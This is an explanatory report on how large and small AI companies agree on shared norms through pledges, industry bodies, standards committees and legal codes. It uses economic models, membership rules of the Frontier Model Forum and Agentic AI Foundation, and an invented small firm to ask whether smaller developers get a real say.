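# How AI companies of different sizes agree on shared norms, and whether smaller firms are included

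## What shared norms between AI companies are, and what it means for a small firm to be included

Shared norms between AI companies are rules of conduct that several companies accept, whether or not a law backs them. They cover matters such as how to test a model before release, report its faults, and protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Companies agree on these rules through public pledges, trade bodies, standards committees and codes that a law calls for. The firms range from some of the most valuable in the world to start-ups a few months old, and they do not all take part on the same terms.

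The simplest case of a shared norm is a promise to test models before release. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made this promise to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) commits them to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", with independent experts doing part of the work. They also promise to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do. The document sets no penalty, so a company that broke its promise would have faced mainly bad press. Companies that had not joined could release untested models without breaking any promise.

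### How norms differ from law

In writing on governance, "hard law" means statutes and regulations, while "soft law" means standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles, which are not enforceable by themselves. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, says that soft law on AI has grown much faster than hard law. It cites a survey of more than 600 soft-law programmes and a dataset of more than 1,400 standards.

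The practical difference shows when a company does not do what it agreed to. At the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute could do little more than ask again.

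By comparison, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers of the most capable models to write and publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a state civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

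Norms and law also overlap in Europe. The European Commission has asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards to match the requirements of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. Faveri and colleagues explain that a system that meets those standards will be presumed to meet the Act's requirements. A company may in principle show compliance another way, but it then has to make the case itself, so a firm without lawyers can find these voluntary standards hard to refuse.

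### Where companies make them

No single body makes rules for AI. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe a web of overlapping forums. They favour keeping it decentralised because they doubt that any one institution could keep up with the technology's pace and breadth. Five kinds of setting matter for companies.

A joint statement is the loosest form of shared norm. A few companies agree on a text and publish it under their own names, with no government or standing organisation in charge. Whoever starts the draft decides which other companies to invite.

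In a government-brokered pledge, such as the 2023 White House commitments, officials bring companies together and announce the result. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations committed to publishing safety frameworks. The signatories included Google, Microsoft and Samsung, as well as much smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral AI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the pledge. Other pledges are narrower. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page White House Accord of September 2026 had six signatories and that President Trump called it "morally binding".

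Industry membership bodies last longer than any single agreed text. Companies join them, often fund them, and develop common practices through them over years. The best-known in AI safety is the Frontier Model Forum, which four leading developers founded in 2023. In July 2026, Nvidia announced a newer alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and others to build and share open-source AI safety tools. Its founding members also included Dell, Cisco, Siemens and the delivery company DoorDash. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not listed as members, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. Large firms as well as small ones can be absent from such bodies, either because the members exclude them or because they choose not to join.

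Technical standards committees work more slowly and more formally. Experts meet within an organisation such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to draft a standard that any company may adopt. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems, is the most widely accepted AI standard so far.

These committees aim for consensus in a specific sense. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note in the entry, consensus need not mean unanimity.

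Under this definition, one small company that keeps objecting to the end has a claim to be heard but probably not a veto, because the others can decide that one small company is not an "important part" of the interests concerned. Thirty small companies with the same objection would be harder to dismiss, but they would first have to find one another, and then each keep someone in the process long enough for the opposition to count as sustained.

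The last setting is a code of practice under a law. The law states a general duty, and the code lists measures a company can use to show it has met that duty. The main case is the EU code for general-purpose AI models. Independent chairs wrote it and hundreds of participants sent in feedback, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### What counts as a small firm

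An AI company's size has at least four measures: staff, revenue, capital raised, and computing power. New AI companies are often large by one measure and small by another.

Discovery Loop is an extreme case. Jeff Dean, formerly of Google, founded it with three colleagues in August 2026 to build AI for science and engineering. By early December it had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion in a seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). That is about $28 million per person. Dean also says the company already runs experiments on a scale comparable with much larger organisations, though this is the company's own assessment.

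Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, describes a growing group of similar start-ups, called "neolabs", that do research before they build products. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 with nothing on sale. AMI Labs had raised about the same in March, and Mirendil $200 million in June. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has no product either. After an investment from Nvidia, it expected to have ten times its computing power within twelve months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. These firms have tiny revenues, but some have more capital than most of the world's software companies.

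Whether a firm counts as small depends on what the rule measures. Under the European Commission's *SME definition*, a small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A company with few enough staff and a billion dollars in the bank can qualify if it sells almost nothing, because it needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. With 43 staff, it would even count as a "small" enterprise, for which the limits are 50 staff and €10 million in turnover. However, a firm that belongs to a larger group may have to count the group's figures as well as its own.

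California's SB 53 combines two other measures, computing power and revenue. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its obligations fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with no sales could therefore train a model above the computing threshold and still not count as "large".

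What matters most for making norms is whether anyone at the company has time to read a draft and respond to it, and none of these figures measures that. Discovery Loop could quickly hire a policy team if it wanted one. A firm of 150 people with thin margins might not be able to, though it has more than three times as many employees.

This report discusses four kinds of company. Well-resourced developers, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, build leading models and employ full-time policy staff. Smaller model developers, such as Cohere, train their own models with a fraction of the money. Early-stage companies are young, have few staff and are usually funded by investors; the neolabs are the richest of them. Downstream developers build products on another company's model, as when a firm turns a purchased language model into a tool for accountants. (EU law has a wider term, "downstream provider",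 which also covers companies that build products on their own models.) The groups overlap, since many early-stage companies are also downstream developers.

### Four degrees of inclusion

Saying that a norm "included" smaller firms can mean very different things. Suppose Tarn, an invented company of thirty people with no full-time policy staff, trains its own speech model and sells it to hospitals.

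One Monday, a group of larger developers sends Tarn a finished statement on testing medical models and invites it to sign by Friday. Tarn's name may appear in the announcement beside companies a thousand times its size, but Tarn cannot change the statement's wording.

The next year a public agency posts a draft code on its website and invites everyone, including Tarn, to comment within four weeks. Tarn's chief engineer writes three pages arguing that the testing schedule is designed for a staff of hundreds. This is better than Monday's email because the text can still change. But Tarn does not see how the drafters weigh its three pages against the sixty that a larger company sent, and it may never learn why they left the schedule unchanged.

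Then a working group offers the engineer a seat, and Tarn is present at the drafting. The engineer hears the arguments firsthand and can propose different wording before the text is final. But when the group's chair settles the final text, Tarn has no formal way to block it.

Tarn needs a vote for that, so it joins a standards committee and receives a ballot. Under the rules of ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, members can vote yes, yes with comment, or no with reasons, or they can abstain. A member who votes no should, if possible, propose specific wording or actions that would resolve the objection. The rule is sensible because it helps get a document finished, but it also means that an effective "no" takes work, and that work takes up a larger share of Tarn's week than it would for a company with a standards department.

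A higher one of these four degrees does not always include the lower ones. Tarn may pay its membership fee and have a vote, while its engineer is too busy to attend the fortnightly calls where the text is drafted. It then votes on a document that other companies wrote, and a seat without a vote at the drafting stage might have served it better. Lists of signatories, which are usually what the public sees, show only the weakest degree. Cohere and Mistral AI certainly signed the Seoul commitments, but the list does not show how much of the text they contributed.

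### Being bound and having a say

Under the EU's arrangements, a firm can have a say in rules that do not bind it, or be bound by rules it had no say in. Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, an annotated copy of the AI Act's provision on codes, lists downstream providers among those who may support the drafting. The duties that the code covers fall on the providers of general-purpose models, so a company that only builds products on those models can help shape a code written for its suppliers.

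The opposite case is more worrying for a firm like Tarn. Under the same article, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, the Commission's AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to adhere to a code, whether or not they helped draft it. The Commission may also approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union. A provider that was too small or too new to attend the drafting would then work under an officially approved code that it had no chance to debate.

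A firm can also be exempt from a rule without having argued against it. Most of SB 53's obligations don't apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Such an exemption may well help a young company more than a say in the rules would, at least until the company outgrows the limit and has to follow rules that others settled while it was exempt.

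## Why large firms tend to shape shared rules, and why they may still want small ones involved

### The cost of taking part

A seat on a working group costs roughly the same whoever fills it. If it takes half the time of an expert who costs $240,000 a year, plus $20,000 in membership fees and $20,000 in travel, the total is $160,000 a year. For Tarn, the invented speech-model company of thirty people, that is 4% of its $4 million annual revenue, or about two weeks' sales, while a company with annual revenue of $200 billion takes in that much in about 25 seconds.

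The large firm can therefore join ten groups at once and pay more people to read drafts between meetings, while Tarn can join one group at most, even if everyone involved would welcome it.

Revenue is a poor measure for the neolabs, which sell little or nothing. For Discovery Loop, $160,000 is about 0.013% of the $1.2 billion it has raised. But it is short of people. It has only 43 staff, and half of one expert's time may well be time that would otherwise go into building the model.

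US lobbying figures give some idea of the real gap, though most shared norms are not laws. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That is about ten times Tarn's entire staff. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying that quarter and OpenAI $1 million, both well below the largest technology companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). A young company can buy this kind of capacity quickly once it has the money. By the second quarter Anthropic was spending $1.97 million, more than double what it spent a year earlier and more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

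Small firms could also share the cost. Thirty companies like Tarn could jointly hire one expert for about $5,300 each, or 0.13% of revenue. They might still get less attention than a large firm. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a paper that uses submissions to the EU's consultation on AI, cites earlier research showing that smaller associations more often meet lower-ranking officials or get no meeting at all.

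### The cost of complying

Following a rule can also cost about the same for every firm, which means a higher cost per unit for firms that sell less. Suppose a norm for medical speech models requires a yearly outside test and a staffed line for reporting faults, which together cost any developer $600,000 a year. Tarn sells 2 million hours of transcription a year at $2 an hour, so the norm costs it 30 cents an hour, or 15% of the price. A rival that sells 200 million hours pays 0.3 cents an hour.

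In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it hurts competitors enough. For example, a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. They thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than selling at a loss to drive them out, because the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first. It can also gain while its rivals stay in business.

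In their model, one dominant firm sets the price, and many small firms sell as much as is profitable at that price. The dominant firm serves the remaining demand, called its residual demand. When a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing each extra unit, they supply less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the quantity it already sells. Its profit is (p − AC) × x, where p is the price, AC its average cost and x the quantity. If x stays the same, the rule increases the dominant firm's profit when it raises p by more than it raises AC.

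Suppose the norm requires a person to check a sample of every transcript. Small firms pay outside contractors 20 cents for each hour transcribed, while the dominant firm does the checks itself for 2 cents. If the price then rises by 5 cents an hour, the dominant firm gains 3 cents on each of its 200 million hours, or $6 million a year. But if hospitals would rather go back to typists than pay more, the price might rise by only 1 cent, and the firm would lose $2 million a year. The strategy therefore works best when customers have few alternatives.

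The argument is weaker for fixed costs. The $600,000 does not change what one more hour of transcription costs Tarn, so Tarn has no reason to sell less or charge more while it stays in business. In this model, the dominant firm gains from a fixed cost only if the cost drives some small firms out or stops new ones from starting. Salop and Scheffman allow for that, but the theory has traditionally dealt with variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. Testing and paperwork are largely fixed costs, so a norm that requires them could hurt small firms for years without raising large firms' profits.

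Small firms don't always lose from costly rules. Salop and Scheffman note that when an industry is hard to enter and its buyers can't easily cut back, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can still raise the industry's profits. An established small developer could then have the same interest in a costly rule as a large one, at the expense of customers.

Data on compliance costs do not fit the simple F/q picture very well. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) uses data on employees' tasks to estimate the share of the wage bill spent on complying with regulation, which averaged 1.34%. If the cost were mainly fixed, the smallest firms should have the highest share. Instead, the share peaks at around 500 employees. In the published version, it is about 47% higher for firms of that size than for the smallest. In an earlier version, their costs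 were nearly 40% above those of both small and large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*.

Exemptions for small firms probably explain part of this, and some small firms may not comply. The wage data also leave out companies that never started because the rules deterred their founders. The study covers US regulation in general, so it is only a rough guide to AI norms. Still, it suggests that a developer with a few hundred staff may be worse placed than Tarn.

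### The first draft

A group that meets to write a norm needs a starting text, and a company with an internal testing policy can circulate one the same day. The other members then tend to argue about its thresholds and wording, and seldom about whether to start from a different text.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and found this worry among them. The company practices they discuss include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the firm's own safety measures, and the 2023 White House commitments. One think-tank executive said such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then avoid new spending, while their competitors would have to meet the same standard.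 In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the large firm's average cost would not change, so any rise in price would be profit.

Another reason to start from a large firm's policy, and an innocent one, is that someone has tried it out. A first draft by Tarn's engineer might be easier for small firms to follow, but it could miss a fault that appears only in much larger models. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of agenda-setting is not always harmful.

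Large firms also have an advantage when the discussion turns technical. The same former staffer compared arguing with AI companies over details to arguing about strategy with the military, which has the statistics and can always produce more. The staffer was talking about governments, but Tarn would be in much the same position in a working group. Its engineer may suspect that a testing threshold is too strict, while the large firm has results from hundreds of tests.

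### When staying away makes sense

Economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action offers a different explanation for the missing small firms. When many people would benefit from something whether or not they help provide it, their common interest may not be enough to get it done (Olson, 2008, *collective action*). Each has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

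Suppose a shared test for medical speech models costs $2 million to develop and is worth $20 million to the industry, because hospitals trust the products more. The largest firm gets 60% of the benefit, or $12 million, so it would pay the whole $2 million even if nobody helped. Tarn gets 1%, or $200,000, whether it contributes or not. A firm gains from paying for everything alone if its share of the benefit is greater than the total cost divided by the total benefit. That threshold is 10% here, so the largest firm would gain and Tarn would not. Olson calls the typical result the "exploitation of the great by the small".

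So Tarn's absence from the working group doesn't prove that anyone excluded it. Paying $160,000 for a seat makes sense for Tarn only if its engineer's participation would make the test worth over $160,000 more to the company. Sharing an expert among the thirty small companies raises the same problem, since each would rather the other twenty-nine paid. One way around this is to offer what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute. For instance, a group might warn its paying members first about new attacks on their models.

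The theory fits best when firms all want the same thing and disagree only about who pays. With rules, they also disagree about what the text should require. The largest firm will pay for a test that suits its own products and staff. Tarn saves $160,000 by not taking part, but it will end up worse off if the finished test needs a team of twenty to run.

### Why a large firm might want its rivals inside

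Large firms have their own reasons to want others to follow a norm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, starts from the pressure to be first. If one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and all of them may end up with riskier products and little change in who is ahead.

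They treat this as a game in which each company either invests properly in safety ("cooperates") or doesn't ("defects"). Let p be the probability, in one company's eyes, that the other will cooperate. The company receives a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. It does better to cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With invented values of a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, the company should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. If customers start to avoid untested models, so that c falls to 6, the threshold drops to one-half. Askell and colleagues list five things that favor cooperation: more trust (a higher p), a better outcome when everyone cooperates (a higher a), a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (a higher b), a smaller gain for one that defects alone (a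 lower c), and a worse outcome when everyone defects (a lower d).

A rival outside the norm lowers p only if it is close enough to take customers. Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leading companies are close together. By this logic, a large developer has much more reason to bring in a neolab with a billion dollars than to bring in a firm like Tarn.

If one developer's accident could bring public anger or a harsh new law down on all developers, a large firm needs every developer to be careful, including the small ones. If each of twenty developers independently has a 95% chance of following the norm, the chance that all twenty follow it is only 36%. Raising each developer's chance to 99% would increase that to 82%.

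Both arguments explain why a large firm would want small ones to follow a rule, but not why it would want their help writing it. Asking them to sign a finished text might be enough. The best argument for involving them in the drafting is practical. If a company of thirty people can't carry out a rule, its signature is worth little, and someone who works there is well placed to point out the problem before the text is final.

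Askell and colleagues' argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they acknowledge that latecomers do better in many markets. They also note that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects US nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest that this may be because a federal regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real penalties. The White House commitments of 2023, which had no penalties, look more like Responsible Care.

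### Telling expertise from self-interest

Large developers also know things that small ones can't, such as how the most capable models fail. That makes their advice valuable and hard to check. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed saw this at a hearing on cryptocurrency. An exchange had hired former senior officials, who gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company.

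The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Who turns up | What they write | Who complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part is a fixed cost | Firms with policy staff | A text that overlooks small firms' problems | Small firms try, and some fail |
| Raising rivals' costs | Large firms, keen to bind others | Measures that cost rivals more | Large firms; some small ones close |
| Free riding | Mostly the largest firms | As much as the largest firm will pay for | Small firms, where it suits them |
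| Gains from cooperation | Large firms and their closest rivals | Measures that rivals can afford and others can check | Most firms, while they trust the rest |
| Expertise | Firms with the most capable models | Measures aimed at faults they have seen | Firms whose models have those faults |

Some of these explanations can be tested. If cost keeps small firms away, paying for their time and travel should bring them in. If they are free riding, many will still stay away, or attend and say little.

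A norm's resemblance to a large firm's own policy reveals very little about the firm's motives, because expertise and self-interest both predict it. The firm's reaction to a proposed cheaper measure that would catch the same faults is more informative. A firm that mainly wants a safe industry should welcome the measure, while one that wants to burden its rivals has a reason to object. It also counts in a firm's favour if it proposes something it doesn't already do, or if experts with no stake in the matter arrive at the same threshold. Most of this happens in private, though. Wei and colleagues cite reporting that many companies support regulation publicly but are much less keen on it in private.

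### Research on capture

Researchers usually discuss these worries as "capture", meaning that firms steer a rule-making process towards their own interests. Most research on capture in AI concerns governments, so it applies only indirectly to the rules that companies write for themselves.

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to an outcome that goes against the public interest. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Interviewees named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13. Influence through academia came up in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose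 AI.

The interviews gave little support to the idea that companies use rules to raise their rivals' costs. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said that developers had yet to make a commercial success of their products, which was a fair point in early 2024 but isn't now. The other thought that regulatory barriers mattered little compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs. That may be true of frontier models, but a company like Tarn doesn't have to pay for training runs of that size.

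Most interviewees feared weak regulation, or none. One described a scenario that would hurt small firms directly, in which companies get lawmakers to shift requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the many downstream businesses that deploy those models.

These counts show what experts believed, and the interviewers had first shown them a list of possible channels. The researchers also chose not to approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the sample lacks people who could have described those companies' motives firsthand.

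In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 mechanisms and identify 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two of the mechanisms are especially relevant to small firms. In one, a consortium sets standards without involving other affected parties. In the other, large companies recruit SMEs to oppose a policy, so small firms appear in the debate but argue for the large companies' position. Neither was among the ten most frequent mechanisms, which included disregarding existing laws and interpreting them in contentious ways.

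The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. When two annotators labelled the articles separately, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, and they settled the rest by discussion. The study is better evidence that people report these tactics than of how common the tactics are.

A third study directly tested one suspected tactic, "information capture", which means gaining an advantage by sending regulators more technical material than others can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but at equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as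 those from businesses. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture.

The study found that trade associations cite more law and government material than individual businesses do. It sorted commenters by type of organisation, not size, so it doesn't show how a start-up's comments compare with Google's. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that larger companies may have more control over what trade associations decide. If so, a large company can in effect comment twice, under its own name and through an association that speaks for the industry.

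Tran and colleagues had no data on outcomes, because many of the proposals have not led to regulation. They repeat a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule can match one group's wishes without that group having captured anyone. Even when an agency visibly responds to a comment, the response may have little effect on the rule. They cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text.

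## Who may join: the membership rules of industry bodies

An industry body writes its norms with its members, so its admission rules largely determine who can discuss a draft before the public sees it. Some bodies admit very few companies. The Frontier Model Forum grew from four members to six in its first year and then stopped growing. By contrast, the Agentic AI Foundation, which develops open standards for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), passed 300 members within a year of its launch.

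### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, in a joint statement that Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. They wanted it to identify best practices, support safety research and help companies and governments share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, includes no announcements of later members.

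According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must meet three criteria:

- **Frontier capability.** It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models, or to deploy them at scale.
- **A record on safety.** It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. Its internal reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including outside evaluations and independent studies of the effects on society.
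- **A commitment to contribute.** It must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

Tarn, the invented company of thirty people, would fail the capability test because a speech model is not a general-purpose model. It would also struggle to afford membership. The Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If the six members split the $3 million evenly, each would pay $500,000 a year, an eighth of Tarn's revenue. The Forum doesn't publish the actual fee, and members may not all pay the same.

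Executive director Chris Meserole runs the Forum, and a board of representatives from its member companies oversees the work. In December 2025 each of the six companies had one representative, with job titles including head of global affairs, head of national security policy and chief responsible AI officer. A company without policy staff would have nobody in a similar role to send.

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum also promised to set up an advisory board within months, with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". In a 2024 description of itself, the Forum still listed the board as a plan, with members to come from universities and civil society. The September 2026 version omits it. Small companies probably lost little, since the plan was never mainly about them, but the only governing board the Forum now describes is made up of its own members.

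### The twelve-month test

The 2023 statement defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition would exclude every model once it was released, because it would then be an existing model itself. The Frontier Model Forum now uses a looser definition for membership. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", on either conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art to bring in more organisations that could contribute.

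In symbols, let s(m) be the score of model m on some test. On date t, the model counts as frontier if

s(m) > B(t),

where B(t) is the best score among the other models that had reached wide use by twelve months before t. A developer can therefore be almost a year behind the leaders and still pass. But B(t) goes up each time a record-setting model has its first birthday, so a developer that stops improving will eventually fail.

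The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a rough idea of who would pass. The Forum does not use the index, so what follows is only an illustration.

On 5 December 2026, only models released by 5 December 2025 count towards the bar. The best of these, Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, scores 153. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, the best score on the index in late November 2026 was 173, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked 55th of 242 models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the top two models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The bar is thus about 20 points below the leaders.

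The next table compares six developers outside the Forum with that bar. It uses each developer's best model of those Epoch AI had scored by early August 2026, so newer releases could change the results.

| Developer | Model | Score | Above 153 (5 December)? | Above 155 (from 11 December)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | Yes | No |
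| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | No | No |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | No | No |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | No | No |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | No | No |

The last column is there because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 155, on 11 December 2025. Once that model is a year old, DeepSeek will no longer pass unless it has released something better since the summer. Epoch AI's 90% range is 151 to 155 for Gemini 3 Pro, 152 to 156 for DeepSeek's model and 150 to 154 for Z.ai's, so neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai clearly passes or fails. Moonshot passes by a wider margin. Mistral falls well short, since its April 2026 model scores about the same as OpenAI's o1, which came out some sixteen months earlier, in December 2024.

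A firm must also keep passing after it first qualifies. By late November 2027 the bar will be at least 173 if today's best model stays in wide use. Moonshot would need to gain about 16 points by then. The frontier as a whole has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

A high score is not strictly necessary, though. The capability criterion requires the expertise and resources to develop frontier models *or* to deploy them at scale. The 2023 version required companies to do both. A cloud company could now qualify by offering another developer's model to many customers. Safe Superintelligence, which has plenty of capital and no product, could argue that it has the expertise and resources. It would then have to show a safety record, which is harder for a company that hasn't released anything.

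### What members see and outsiders don't

Much of the Forum's work is free for anyone to read. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), safety thresholds and the security of AI agents. A small developer can copy the practices they describe without paying for membership.

It can also benefit from research that the members helped pay for. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme funded by the four founders and several philanthropists, gave about $9 million to 23 recipients in its first two rounds. One result is a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test.

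The information members share privately is harder to replace. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and dangerous capabilities. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards), according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop practice documents and test data for prompts that could help with biological or cyber attacks. These benefits are selective incentives in Olson's sense. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", so Tarn would have to wait.

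The Forum's method for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is, released in November 2026, shows how far outsiders can take part in the rest of its work. The method combines scores for how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) likened it to CVSS, the system security teams use to rank software flaws.

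In the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, Anthropic's head of public affairs says that security experts from the member companies developed the framework. Executives from five members praise it there. None is from Meta, which may still be a member. Non-members have until 21 December 2026 to send comments, which the Forum will review "in consultation with our members". Small developers can therefore comment on the framework, but larger companies wrote it and will help decide what to do with the comments.

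Small firms' comments may be most useful at this early stage. The Forum calls the method preliminary and still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If only a large security team can apply the method consistently, a firm like Tarn could find that out in an afternoon.

### Wider doors

The Agentic AI Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. It had 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and it admits companies that have never trained a model. The smallest members pay $10,000 a year, or half that if they already belong to the Linux Foundation. For Tarn, this is 0.25% of revenue.

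The fee for this basic level, called Silver, depends on the number of employees, including those of any parent company, so a large company can't pay less by joining through a small subsidiary. The fee doesn't depend on how much money a company has, so Discovery Loop, with 43 employees and $1.2 billion, would pay the same as Tarn. Small firms pay more per employee. Tarn's fee comes to $333 per employee, while a company with 5,000 employees pays $95,000, or $19 each.

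A company's rights depend on its membership level. Under the terms the Agentic AI Foundation listed in December 2026, a Silver member can join, propose and chair working groups, which gives it a real chance to take part in drafting. Only Platinum membership, which costs $350,000 to $370,000 and is limited to eight companies, comes with a seat on the governing board. Gold members pay $200,000 to $220,000 and may nominate someone for election to a shared seat. Non-profits, universities and government bodies can join for free but cannot vote.

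All eight Platinum places are taken. NinjaTech AI, a member company, lists the holders as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of the eight belong to the Frontier Model Forum, either directly or through a parent company. The board's chair works for Amazon Web Services, according to TelcoNews' *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* (2026). Hundreds of companies can take part in the technical work, but much the same large developers that make up the Forum have a guaranteed say in budgets and project approvals.

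Some developers disliked this from the start, and one called it "a pay for access model" on a web-standards mailing list in December 2025. Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that other standards bodies charge fees too, and that the money mostly pays the staff who run them. That is a fair defence of charging for membership, but it doesn't explain why the members who pay the most should get board seats.

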